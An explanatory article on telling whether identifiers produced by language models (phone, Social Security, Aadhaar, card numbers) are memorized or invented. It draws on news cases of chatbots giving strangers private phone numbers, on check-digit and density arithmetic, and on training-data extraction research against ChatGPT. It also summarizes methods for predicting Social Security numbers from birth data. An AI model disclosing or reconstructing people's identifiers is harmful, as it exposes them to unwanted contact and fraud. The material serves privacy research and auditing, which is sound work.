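# Telling memorized real identifiers from invented ones in the output of language models

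## What it means for a model to recall an identifier or invent one

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Its output sometimes includes identifiers, which are strings with a fixed format that each point to one person, account or thing. Examples are phone numbers, national identity numbers, payment card numbers, and the access keys that programs use to log in to online services. When a model produces an identifier, it may be reproducing one from the text it learned from, which researchers call memorization and treat as a privacy problem. It may also be inventing a string in the right format that did not appear in that text, which is called hallucination and counts as an accuracy problem. The output looks the same in both cases, and an invented phone number can still belong to a real person. Computer security and privacy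 research has produced tests that help tell the cases apart, though researchers designed many of them for longer and more varied text than a nine-digit number.

On November 20, 2026, the Spanish newspaper El País reported a case that is still unresolved (Pérez Colomé, 2026). In August, a woman messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund for a pharmacy order. When he explained that he was a private individual, she sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other strangers contacted him about the price of a laser treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning. Fernando counted at least eight messages or calls between August and October. Most of those he could trace led to Gemini Flash, but one led to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had given his number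 to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), AI safety researcher Linda Petrini similarly thinks the assistants may be picking up numbers that appear next to businesses on certain web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia who is also affiliated with Cambridge, suggested that there may be no business listing at all. Models produce digits unevenly, so some combinations recur without any record behind them. *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that Google also spoke of a possible hallucination, and that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

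The evidence is mixed. The empty search counts against a page that is online now, but not against an old directory that has since disappeared. A previous owner would explain one wrong business, but hardly a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant together, unless the number once appeared in a general listing. The ChatGPT episode slightly supports Petrini's explanation, since two companies could have trained their models on the same web page. Hernández-Orallo's explanation requires both models to tend to produce the same digits, though they might if they were trained on much of the same web text. It isn't very surprising that the number has an owner, because if models overproduce some set of numbers, a few will belong to people, and newspapers will hear about the problem from them.

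### Origin and ownership

Much of the confusion in such stories comes from conflating where the string came from with whether it belongs to anyone.

A *recalled* identifier is one that the model emits because that string was in its training data. A *copied* identifier comes from the prompt, an attached document or a search result that the assistant has just fetched. An *invented* identifier is one that the model composes from learned patterns without having stored that string. Finding a string in the training data does not prove that the model recalled it, since a model could produce, for example, a number with its digits in counting order whether or not that number occurred there.

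Ownership depends on whether a phone company, a bank or a state has issued the string to someone, not on anything in the model. The two questions combine as follows.

| Origin | The string belongs to someone | The string belongs to no one |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | A real person's number or a working key resurfaces from training data | A placeholder, or a number that has gone out of use |
| Copied | The number on a page the assistant has just opened: the right one, a stranger's or a fraudster's | A dead number on an old page |
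| Invented | A coincidental match | A string that leads nowhere |

A *placeholder* is a dummy identifier that appears often in documentation, such as the sample key in a programming manual. Models can reproduce placeholders exactly, which is true recall but reveals nobody's secret. A *coincidental match* is an invented identifier that happens to belong to a real person or account. How often that happens depends on how much of the number range is in use, which varies greatly between formats.

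The table does not show whether a string is attached to the right name. If Petrini is right, Gemini recalled or copied Fernando's real phone number and gave it for businesses that never had it. Neither a user who dials the number nor a journalist with a screenshot can tell whether Gemini recalled, copied or invented it.

### Other incidents, and the problem of live search

Earlier cases fit the table just as loosely. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, in the United Kingdom, asked Meta's assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry with AI-generated text in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies this as a leak, which implies that the number came from stored data. The number clearly belonged to a real person, but its origin was unclear,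 and Smethurst could not have distinguished a leaked number from an invented one that happened to match.

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported further cases in *MIT Technology Review*. According to SOFX's *AI Chatbots Doxxed Users by Giving Out Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a software developer in Israel heard from a stranger on WhatsApp in March after Gemini had put the developer's number into customer service instructions. apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%* (2026) names the developer as Daniel Abraham and the service as PayBox. In April a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington was testing Gemini when it produced a colleague's personal cell phone number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) connects Guo's article to continuing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria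 Gueorguieva on finding personal information through chatbots. SOFX also quotes a Reddit user whose situation closely resembles Fernando's. The user was getting calls from people looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith, and wrote that callers often named "Google's AI" as the source of the number. Google told *MIT Technology Review* that it has safeguards against personal information in its AI features and reviews requests for removal.

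Any of these numbers could have come from live search. Elia points out that an assistant may retrieve a phone number from the internet or generate it from patterns learned in training, and the published accounts rarely establish which happened. The clearest candidate for copying comes from *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), in which the journalist Matt Novak asked several chatbots for Novak's own number. ChatGPT gave an old address and a real number that Novak had held for many years but no longer uses. Both seem to come from a PDF of a public records request that Novak sent to a US agency in 2016. If ChatGPT opened that PDF during the conversation, its answer is not evidence of what the model had stored. When asked for another number for a Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and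 Gemini all declined to give Novak's number, though Gemini correctly named Novak as the owner of another number that the journalist hands out freely. The refusals are not evidence about memory either, because a model can decline to print a number it has stored.

Copying can also cause harm. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, quotes Petrini on Google's AI summaries, which have shown false customer service numbers that fraudsters had planted on the web. Such a number belongs to someone who wants people to call it.

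### The quantities that tests compare

Models do not handle text letter by letter. They work in *tokens*, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these, and since the products get very small it is customary to take logarithms and add them up. For a string *s* made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, after a prompt *c*, the *log-probability* is

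log P(s | c) = log P(t₁ | c) + log P(t₂ | c, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For simplicity, suppose each digit of a nine-digit number is one token. A model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so the probability of the whole number is one in a billion, or −29.9 bits as a base-2 logarithm. If a model instead gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole number is 0.39, or −1.4 bits.

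The software generates the text a user sees by *sampling*. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. At the lowest temperature, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt tends to give the same number every time, whether or not the model stored it. One answer is therefore weak evidence of the probabilities behind it, and an answer that never changes may only reflect the temperature setting.

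A model may also give a string a high log-probability because the string is easy to guess. To check for this, testers can use a *reference model*, a comparable model that did not train on the record. Suppose the model under test gives a number a log-probability of −1.4 bits and the reference model gives it −29.9. Memory of the record is the obvious explanation for the 28.5-bit gap. If both give −8 bits because the digits run in counting order, there is no gap to explain. A suitable reference model is hard to find because outsiders do not have a version of Gemini trained without one particular web page. Another company's model may well have trained on the same page, and if both models recall the number, it will wrongly appear easy to guess.

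The *chance baseline* is the rate of matches to expect if the model had never seen the records in question. Suppose one in five valid phone numbers has a subscriber (the true figure varies by country and format). Then about 20 of every 100 invented numbers will have subscribers by chance, so finding 21 in a sample of 100 is not evidence that the model memorized any of them.

Fernando's case allows a rough calculation of this sort. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, which leaves about 200 million possibilities. Suppose chatbots invented ten million numbers in those three months, spread evenly over the range, and somebody used every one. The expected number of people with eight or more contacts would be about 0.0000002. Producing about a dozen such people would take a hundred million invented and used numbers, more than two for every inhabitant of Spain. An even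 spread therefore can't explain Fernando's case. Something made his number likelier than others, and both experts suggest a possible cause.

The baseline also depends on what the user asked. Nobody asked Gemini for Fernando's number, so any subscriber in Spain could have been the victim. Novak asked for Novak's own number and got it. A model that guessed the right area code would still have had only a one in several million chance of guessing the other seven digits. For practical purposes, that rules out invention and leaves recall or copying. The same applies to the colleague's number in Washington if the question named the colleague.

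Any test that sorts strings into recalled and not recalled makes mistakes. Its *false positive rate* is the share of strings absent from the training data that it wrongly classifies as recalled. When true recall is rare, even a small rate can make most of the flagged strings false positives. Suppose a model prints 10,000 numbers, of which 100 come from its training data, and a test catches 80 of those. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in seven flagged numbers is real. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it wrongly flags about ten, and nearly nine in ten flagged numbers are real. For someone who wants to accuse a company of leaking one particular number, the false positive rate is arguably a test's most important property.

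### What the evaluator can get at

Access determines which of these quantities a person can compute. There are roughly five levels of access, and a company's own staff may have all of them.

- Output only. The evaluator types prompts and reads answers, as Novak did, often without knowing whether the assistant ran a search. Repeating prompts, rewording them and looking up the results is about all that is possible.
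- Token probabilities. Some services return the log-probabilities of the tokens they print, which shows whether the model was nearly certain of a number or drew it from many rivals.
- Weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them can run it with no search tool attached, which rules out copying from the web, and can compute the log-probability of any string at all, including ones that the model never printed.
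- Training data. With the text itself an evaluator can look for the string. If it is absent in every form and spelling, the model did not recall it. If it is present, recall becomes possible but remains unproven.
- The ability to retrain. Training the model again without the record, and checking whether the number still appears, tests the "because" in the definition directly. For a large commercial model the cost makes this unrealistic, so researchers do it with small models or plant test strings before training begins.

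Fernando was below even the lowest level, because he had not held the conversations himself and saw only the screenshots that strangers chose to send him. Google could in principle check whether Gemini searched the web before it answered and whether the number occurs in the training text. These two checks would do much to settle the dispute between Petrini and Hernández-Orallo.

### Why the verdict matters

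The remedy depends on where the number came from. If the model recalled it from training, the company needs to remove it from the training data before the next model or suppress it in the current one. If the system copied it from a web page, the page or the search tool needs correcting. If the model invented it, there is no record to delete, and the useful fix is to make the system better at replying that it has no number for the pharmacy, or to have it give one only when it can link to the pharmacy's own site. A filter that blocks a specific number works in all these cases, but it protects only people who have noticed the problem and complained. Petrini told El País that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. If Hernández-Orallo is right, such a filter is about all the companies could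 offer.

Invented identifiers can still cause harm. Fernando gets just as many calls whether the model recalled his number or invented it, and one of the strangers sent him details of a medical treatment with her name and photograph. Courts may not give much weight to the difference either. *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports a German ruling that holds Google responsible for a false answer in its AI search mode, which had attributed another person's crime to a doctor. It was the second German decision to treat such answers as Google's own statements. Because the case concerned an accusation and not a phone number, it gives at most an indication of how a court would treat Fernando's complaint.

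For data protection law, on the other hand, origin matters a great deal. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. If a model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. Regulators must assess anonymity case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. A model built to answer questions about specific people with data from its training does not count as anonymous.

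Under this test, a model's claim to anonymity is hard to defend if ordinary users can get a real person's phone number out of the training data by asking for a pharmacy. A purely coincidental match seems to fall outside the test, which concerns people whose data went into training, because the owner of an invented number need not be one of them. However, the Board also says that someone may extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from a model, and it wants evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data. On that wording, the output might well count if a model learned a person's name from the web and invented a phone number to go with it, even though the model stored no number.

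The Board also treats passing tests against widely known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It expects regulators to consider how often, how widely and how well a company has tested, and to demand more of a model open to the public than of one that only employees can use. A company that cannot document effective measures may be in breach of its duty of accountability, regardless of what its model has stored. If the original training was unlawful and the model still contains personal data, whether it is lawful to run the model is assessed case by case. When another company deploys the model, regulators should ask whether that company appropriately checked how the developer had trained it.

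## How identifier formats work, and how often an invented number belongs to someone

For some national identity numbers, the number of strings the format allows and the number the issuer has handed out are both public, and together they are enough to work out how often an invented number belongs to someone. Anyone can also check by hand, without access to the model, whether a string obeys the format's rules, though the result usually shows rather little.

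### Five formats

The US Social Security number has nine digits in groups of three, two and four. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the first group is never 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, the middle group is never 00, and the last is never 0000. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999, or 888,931,098, valid numbers. There is no check digit (a digit computed from the others to catch typing errors), so about 89 percent of all nine-digit strings are valid. A string that starts with 9 is not a valid Social Security number but may still identify someone, because the US gives separate taxpayer numbers, which always start with 9, to people who are not eligible for a Social Security number (Nguyen, 2023, *Will we ever run out of Social Security numbers?*).

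Until June 25, 2011, the digits of a Social Security number also reflected where and when a person had applied. The first three, called the area number, depended on the state, according to an archived page of the Social Security Administration. Oregon had 540 to 544, and Pennsylvania had 159 to 211. The agency started the middle two, the group number, with the odd numbers from 01 to 09, followed by the even numbers from 10 to 98, the even numbers from 02 to 08, and the odd numbers from 11 to 99, according to a guide on the website of the digital rights group EFF. It assigned the last four digits in ascending order as it processed applications. Since that date the agency has assigned numbers at random, partly to make them harder to reconstruct from public information. People who already had a number kept it, so most numbers in circulation still follow the old pattern.

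The designers of India's Aadhaar number wanted it to have no pattern. In *A UID Numbering Scheme*, Kanakia, Nadhamuni and Sarma (2010) proposed twelve digits. For a person, the first digit runs from 2 to 9, the next ten are random, and the last is a check digit. They reserved an initial 0 for longer future numbers and an initial 1 for organizations. This leaves 80 billion valid numbers for people. According to Governance Now's *Revisiting foundations of Aadhaar*, their paper became the basis for the number's structure.

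Kanakia and colleagues also suggested a dummy number that the authority would never issue, so that anyone could display it in public. The best-known dummy number in the United States, 078-05-1120, became one by accident. In 1938 a wallet maker in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in every wallet, showing the real number of a company secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher. Many buyers adopted the number as their own, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*. The number passes every format rule. A model that prints it has very likely memorized it, but from a published anecdote rather than a private file.

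China's resident identity number contains far more about its holder. The Chinese State Bureau of Quality and Technical Supervision's *Citizen identification number* (1999) sets out eighteen characters: six digits for the district where the person is registered, eight for the date of birth, three for a sequence code and one check character. The sequence code separates people with the same district and birth date, and it is odd for men and even for women. To get the check character, the issuer multiplies each of the first seventeen digits by a fixed weight, adds the results, divides by 11 and looks up the remainder in a table. In the standard's example, a woman born in the Chaoyang district of Beijing on December 31, 1949, has sequence code 002. The sum is 167 and the remainder is 2, which the table converts to a check value of 10, written as the Roman numeral X.

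The final X surprises people. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *China* (2014) deals only with this X, and includes the same explanation from an official at the Canadian embassy in Beijing. A tester who searches a model's output for runs of eighteen digits will miss the roughly one in eleven valid Chinese numbers that end in X.

Payment card numbers usually have sixteen digits, though American Express uses fifteen. The first six or eight digits identify the bank or other issuer, the last is a check digit, and the digits between them identify the account. A sixteen-digit number with an eight-digit issuer prefix has seven free digits, so each such prefix covers ten million valid numbers. Lists of prefixes are openly available on the web, so a model can start a number with a real bank's prefix without having memorized any customer's card.

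Other identifiers are mostly random. A version-4 UUID (universally unique identifier) is a label that software generates for a file, a user account or a database row. It has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. Six of the bits are fixed and the other 122 are random, so there are 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possibilities. Each computer generates its own UUIDs without a central register, and duplicates are very unlikely because there are so many possibilities. Many access keys also use a long random string, after a short fixed prefix that shows which service they open.

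### What a check digit shows

Card issuers use the Luhn check, named after the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. Here is the calculation for 5105 1051 0510 5100, a test number that payment companies publish for programmers.

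| Step | First four | Second four | Third four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 1 0 5 | 1 0 5 1 | 0 5 1 0 | 5 1 0 0 |
| Double every second digit from the right | 10 1 0 5 | 2 0 10 1 | 0 5 2 0 | 10 1 0 0 |
| Subtract 9 from results above 9 | 1 1 0 5 | 2 0 1 1 | 0 5 2 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Subtotal | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The total is 20, so the number passes, although it is a placeholder and no customer has it. If the third digit were 1 instead of 0, the total would be 22 and the number would fail.

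For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of ten, so a random sixteen-digit string passes one time in ten. The Chinese number has eleven possible check characters, so a random string passes one time in eleven. Some access keys have much stronger checks. GitHub, which hosts software code, ends its tokens with six characters that encode a 32-bit checksum, and a random string would pass that about once in four billion tries.

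If a model invents card numbers without regard to the check digit, 10 percent of them will pass the Luhn check and be false positives in a test of recall. If one in 1,000 of the card numbers the model outputs comes from its training data, about 1,010 of every 10,000 will pass, and ten of those will be recalled numbers. Passing the check therefore raises the probability that a number was recalled from 0.1 percent to only about 1 percent.

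Even that gain depends on the model being bad at computing check digits. A model that works through the sum before it answers, or that can run a short program, can give every invented number a correct last digit, in which case a pass is no evidence of recall. Testers can measure this by asking the model for, say, 1,000 card numbers for fictional customers, removing known test numbers and repeats, and counting how many pass. If the model ignores the rule, about 100 should pass, give or take 20. If 600 pass, the model most likely has learned the rule or has a tool that applies it, and a pass is at most 1.7 times as likely for a recalled number as for an invented one. Large-scale recall could also raise the count, but that would be strange in answers about fictional people.

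Kanakia and colleagues point out that the check digit makes valid numbers sparser but does not prevent guessing, since the method for computing it is public. Microsoft is similarly cautious in its software for detecting sensitive data in documents, which assigns a confidence level of 75 to a string that matches the Chinese format and passes the checksum. The level rises to 85 only if a keyword such as "Resident Identity Card" appears within 300 characters.

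Failing the check is ambiguous too. The Luhn method catches every single-digit error, so a card number that a model recalls with one digit wrong always fails. (It also catches every swap of two neighboring digits except 09 for 90. The Verhoeff method, which Kanakia and colleagues recommended for Aadhaar, catches all such swaps.) A tester who discards failed strings before comparing them with real records will also discard these near-perfect recollections. For a failed sixteen-digit card number, the tester can instead compare the real records with every valid number that differs from it by one digit. There are only sixteen of these, because at each position exactly one replacement digit makes the total a multiple of ten. This takes fairly little work, but it gives sixteen times as many chances for a coincidental match.

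### Density

The density of a format is the share of its valid space that the issuer has given out:

density = issued numbers / valid space

The Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that 548.3 million Social Security numbers had been assigned as of early August 2025. Dividing that by the 888.9 million numbers the format rules allow gives a density of 62 percent. In March 2023, the agency told Nguyen that it had assigned about 531 million numbers and had about 358 million left. These add up to 889 million, which agrees with the total calculated from the format rules. The agency's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2024* (2024) shows 6.9 million numbers issued in 2023. At that pace, the density would reach about 63 percent by the end of 2026.

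When a model makes up a Social Security number at random, the number has probably been issued to someone. About six in ten such numbers should match a record at the Social Security Administration. Some of the holders are dead, because the agency never reuses a number. If about 340 million holders are alive, roughly the population of the United States, a random valid number belongs to a living person about 38 percent of the time.

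Aadhaar is much sparser. The *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026) of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) showed 1.4466 billion numbers generated as of May 2026, or 1.8 percent of the 80 billion possible numbers. The Indian Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026) counts about 1.34 billion live holders, which gives 1.7 percent. Kanakia and colleagues had aimed to keep the density below 5 percent to make guessing hard. Their upper estimate of six billion numbers would have meant 7.5 percent, but India has issued less than a quarter that many.

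A single national density isn't very informative for the Chinese number, because some combinations of district and birth date are much more crowded than many others. Suppose a district's register lists a million people, with birth dates spread evenly over eighty years. About 34 people share each date, and there are 1,000 sequence codes, so the district's density is 3.4 percent. If registrars assign the codes in order from the lowest, nearly all 34 people have codes below 040. The standard's two worked examples use 002 and 001, so a model that imitates such examples would then produce real people's numbers far more often than 3.4 percent of the time.

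Banks do not publish how many cards they have issued under each prefix. If a bank had issued two million cards under an eight-digit prefix, the density would be 20 percent. A matching number alone would be of limited use to a thief, because online shops usually ask for the expiry date and security code as well. No count exists for version-4 UUIDs, but even if computers had generated 10¹⁸ of them, the density would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

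### A bare number and a named person's number

Density gives the chance that an invented number belongs to someone. The chance that it belongs to the person named next to it is far smaller. If every valid number is equally likely to be picked, that chance is 1 divided by the count of valid numbers, regardless of how many other people have numbers.

| Format | Chance that a random valid string belongs to somebody | Chance that it belongs to one named person |
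|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 62 percent | 1 in 889 million |
| Aadhaar | 1.8 percent | 1 in 80 billion |
| Chinese number, with district, birth date and sex already correct | 3.4 percent in the example above | about 1 in 500 |
| Card number, with an eight-digit issuer prefix already correct | 20 percent in the example above | 1 in 10 million |
| Version-4 UUID | effectively zero | effectively zero |

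In the Social Security row, an invented number is 548 million times more likely to belong to anyone at all than to one particular person, because 548 million numbers have been issued. A headline that a chatbot "gave out real Social Security numbers" could therefore be true of a model that had never seen one. If the chatbot gave the correct number for a named person, chance would not explain it, just as with Novak's phone number. Checking the headline only requires confirming that the agency issued the numbers, but checking a named person's number requires knowing that person's true number.

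Testers can lose this advantage by discarding the names. Suppose they ask a model for the Social Security numbers of 10,000 people, get a distinct valid number for each, and have the true numbers for comparison. If the model is equally likely to guess any valid number, the expected number of correct answers is 10,000 / 888.9 million, or about 0.00001. If the testers instead look for each answer anywhere in the list of true numbers, the expected number of matches is 0.11, ten thousand times as many. A single match would be overwhelming evidence against blind guessing in the first comparison but only weak evidence in the second.

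### Expected matches, and what one match is worth

The general formula for comparing bare numbers with a list is short. Let N be the count of distinct valid numbers that the model has printed, M the count of real numbers on the list, and V the valid space. Each invented number has a chance of M / V of being on the list. Adding this up over all N numbers gives

expected coincidental matches = N × M / V

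N counts distinct numbers because a model may print the same number many times, and repeats of a number on the list are only one coincidence. When the expected number of coincidental matches is small compared with N and M, the probability of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−NM/V).

Suppose someone compares 10,000 distinct invented numbers with a leaked file of 50,000 customer records. If they are Social Security numbers, the expected number of chance matches is 10,000 × 50,000 / 888.9 million = 0.56, and the probability of at least one is 43 percent, so finding one is unremarkable. If they are Aadhaar numbers, the expected number is 0.006, so a match would deserve serious attention. For version-4 UUIDs it is about 10⁻²⁸, so any match means that the model recalled or copied the string, or that whoever generated it did not do so at random.

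Counting near misses as matches may catch numbers that a model recalled imperfectly, but it also produces many more coincidental matches. A nine-digit number has about 80 valid neighbors that differ from it in one digit, so accepting them raises the expected count of coincidences in the Social Security example from 0.56 to roughly 45. If a tester reports dozens of numbers within one digit of real records, all of them may be coincidences.

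To judge one particular match, the tester needs Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds reads:

odds of recall after the match = odds before × P(match if recalled) / P(match if invented)

Suppose the tester initially believes that one in 1,000 of the Social Security numbers the model prints comes from the records in question, so the odds that a given number does are 1 to 999 before checking for a match. For simplicity, assume also that a recalled number always matches and that the tester has ruled out copying from the prompt or from a web search. The strength of a match as evidence of recall then depends on what the number matched.

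| The printed number matches | Chance of this if invented | Probability of recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any issued Social Security number | 0.617 | 0.16 percent |
| One of 50,000 records in a leaked file | 0.000056 | 95 percent |
| The number of the person named in the question | 1 in 889 million | over 99.999 percent |

In the first row, discovering that the number has an owner raises the probability of recall only from 0.1 to 0.16 percent. In the second row, the match looks convincing, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the tester had assumed that only one number in a million came from the file, the probability after the match would be 1.7 percent.

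The starting assumption also has to fit the rest of the results. If one in 1,000 printed numbers came from the leaked file, 10,000 printed numbers should have produced about ten matches. A tester who found only one has good reason to think the true rate is lower, and should lower the 95 percent estimate accordingly. Chance alone would produce 0.56 matches on average, so coincidence would be a reasonable explanation for the single match.

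### Why uniform chance is too simple

These calculations treat every valid number as equally likely, but neither models nor issuing authorities generally produce numbers that way. The formula N × M / V still holds if either side is random. If an authority assigns its numbers at random, as Aadhaar's designers intended, a model could print only numbers beginning with 7 and each would still have the same chance as any other valid number of having been assigned. The formula fails when the model tends to produce the same kinds of numbers that the authority tends to issue.

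Social Security numbers have this problem because the agency filled some ranges long before others. Florida had used up its original allotment by 1980, Nguyen reports, so an invented number from that range almost certainly has an owner. The agency opened the area numbers that start with 8 only in 2011. It has issued a little under six million numbers a year since then, or about 80 million in total, from a remaining pool of perhaps 420 million. If it draws evenly from that pool, about 19 percent of the numbers that start with 8 have owners, compared with 62 percent overall. A model that has learned from older documents will presumably imitate older numbers, so more than 62 percent of its inventions would have owners.

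The agency's old list of the highest group number issued in each area can still rule out some numbers. The agency froze the list when it began assigning numbers randomly in 2011. If a model gives a lifelong American born in 1960 a number with an area and group that the agency had not yet issued by then, the number is almost certainly wrong for that person, though it may since have been assigned to a child.

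A guess at a named person's number can beat uniform chance by more, because facts about the person narrow the possibilities. Someone who got a Social Security number in Oregon before 2011 has one of five area numbers, provided the state had not moved on to a new range. That leaves 5 × 99 × 9,999, or about 4.9 million, possibilities instead of 889 million. The Chinese format narrows them much further. If the model has correct information about a person's district, birth date and sex, only about 500 numbers remain. Suppose a tester asks about 1,000 people for whom all this is public. A model that has never seen their identity numbers should get about two completely right if it can compute the check character, and about 0.2 on average if it has to guess that too. A match of seventeen or eighteen characters is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than its length suggests, because fourteen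 of them can come from a biography.

*Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (2009), by Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University, describes how to predict a person's Social Security number from their date and state of birth. Acquisti and Gross used the Death Master File, a public list of dead Americans with their birth dates and Social Security numbers, to work out how numbers had progressed over time in each state. Their predictions worked best for people born after 1988, because by then parents usually applied for a number as soon as a child was born, so the number followed the birth date closely. For people on the list born from 1989 to 2003, they got the first five digits right on the first attempt in 44 percent of cases, and all nine digits within 1,000 attempts in 8.5 percent. A set of 1,000 random guesses would succeed in about one case in 900,000,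 so birth data improved the odds roughly 75,000-fold.

Kanakia and colleagues mention the predictability of US numbers as a reason to make Aadhaar random. That predictability also changes the chance baseline when testing a language model. If the model has seen the birth date and state of an American born in the 1990s, a correct match on the first five digits of that person's Social Security number may be only about twice as likely under recall as under a good guess, even though those digits have 88,902 valid combinations. We would still need to test whether any language model has learned this pattern, but the data for learning it is easy to find. The Social Security Administration tells genealogists that commercial websites offer the death records, usually with free searches.

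This result makes the last row of the Bayes table look weaker. A success rate of 8.5 percent in 1,000 attempts averages out to about one in 12,000 per attempt. If a model could guess that well, and the tester again started from a one in 1,000 probability of recall, a correct full number for a named person would raise that probability to about 92 percent. That is still high, but the model might have guessed the number, a possibility the uniform calculation had excluded.

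The death records are also a plausible source of training data. A model may correctly give a dead person's Social Security number because it has memorized a public genealogy page. This is true recall, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would reveal a living person's number.

Numbers issued since June 2011 avoid most of these difficulties. Birth date and state do not help to predict them, so a number invented by a model has only about a one in 420 million chance of matching that of a named person. But they belong mainly to children and recent immigrants. Their numbers are less likely to have reached the web, and a tester would have more trouble getting permission to use them.

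## Looking the identifier up in training data, registers and live systems

The most direct way to test whether a model recalled a number is to search for it in the model's training text. Companies such as Google and OpenAI keep that text secret, so outsiders usually search a substitute, such as a large public collection of web pages. They can also check a register to see whether someone holds the number, or try a key on the service it opens. A text search gives evidence about where the string came from, but a register shows only whether it belongs to someone. That is almost no evidence of origin for a format such as the Social Security number, where a large share of the possible numbers has been issued.

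### From a model's output to a search

The first step in a lookup is to find the identifiers in the model's output. Programmers usually search all of the output for a pattern, such as groups of three, three and four digits with optional punctuation between them. Pattern matching is fast but misses unusual spellings, such as an email address with "AT" in place of "@". A language model can catch many of these, but it also raises more false alarms.

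The tester then must allow for different punctuation. The number 202-555-0123, from a range the North American numbering plan sets aside for fiction, could appear on a web page with hyphens, dots or spaces, with its area code in parentheses, or as ten digits in a row. Testers who have their own copy of the text can strip out the punctuation and search once. Otherwise they need a separate search for each of the five formats. They don't need to repeat the searches with the country code, because a page that puts +1 in front of the number still contains the number.

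Short numbers turn up in large collections by accident, so finding the digits does not show that the identifier itself was there. Suppose one byte in 10,000 of a 46-terabyte crawl begins a run of nine digits (the true share may be quite different). That makes 4.6 billion runs but only a billion possible nine-digit strings, so each would appear 4.6 times on average, in order numbers, serial numbers and the middle of longer figures. Searching for the number with its hyphens removes most of these accidental matches but misses pages that print it without them. With the same number of sixteen-digit runs, a given random sixteen-digit number would have less than a one in a million chance of appearing by accident.

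The last step is therefore to read the text around each hit. If the right person's name appears next to the number, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. If the page lists the number as somebody else's, the model may have recalled it and attached it to the wrong name, as Petrini suspects in Fernando's case. If the page is a programming manual, the string is probably a placeholder.

The date of a matching page also matters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the main training data for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, end in January 2025. A page that first appeared in summer 2025 is very unlikely to be the source of a number that Gemma 4 prints. The page might contain the number because a chatbot invented it and someone published the answer.

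### A large lookup from 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, applied this kind of lookup to ChatGPT when it ran on the now outdated gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected outputs at scale and labelled anything in 15,000 of them that looked like personal information. They used patterns to find phone and fax numbers, email addresses and street addresses, and a language model to help find malformed versions of these, along with names, birthdays and social media handles. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers searched for the strings in nine terabytes of text from four public training sets: the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma.

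Of the 15,000 outputs, 16.9 percent contained personal information that the researchers also found in this stand-in. Among the outputs with anything resembling personal information, 85.8 percent contained real instances. These percentages imply that about 2,950 outputs had something to look up, of which about 2,530 had a match and about 420 did not.

The 85.8 percent figure counts outputs rather than individual strings, so an output with one real address and three invented phone numbers presumably counts as real. It also pools phone numbers with names and web addresses, which are much easier to find in nine terabytes of text. For both reasons, it doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT's phone numbers that were real. Nasr and colleagues required a verbatim run of at least 50 tokens in their main counts of memorized text, but they looked up the personal details as short strings, which are more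 likely to match by accident. The evidence is much better for long random strings, because a model could hardly have produced them by chance. The outputs included an exact bitcoin address and working web addresses with random components.

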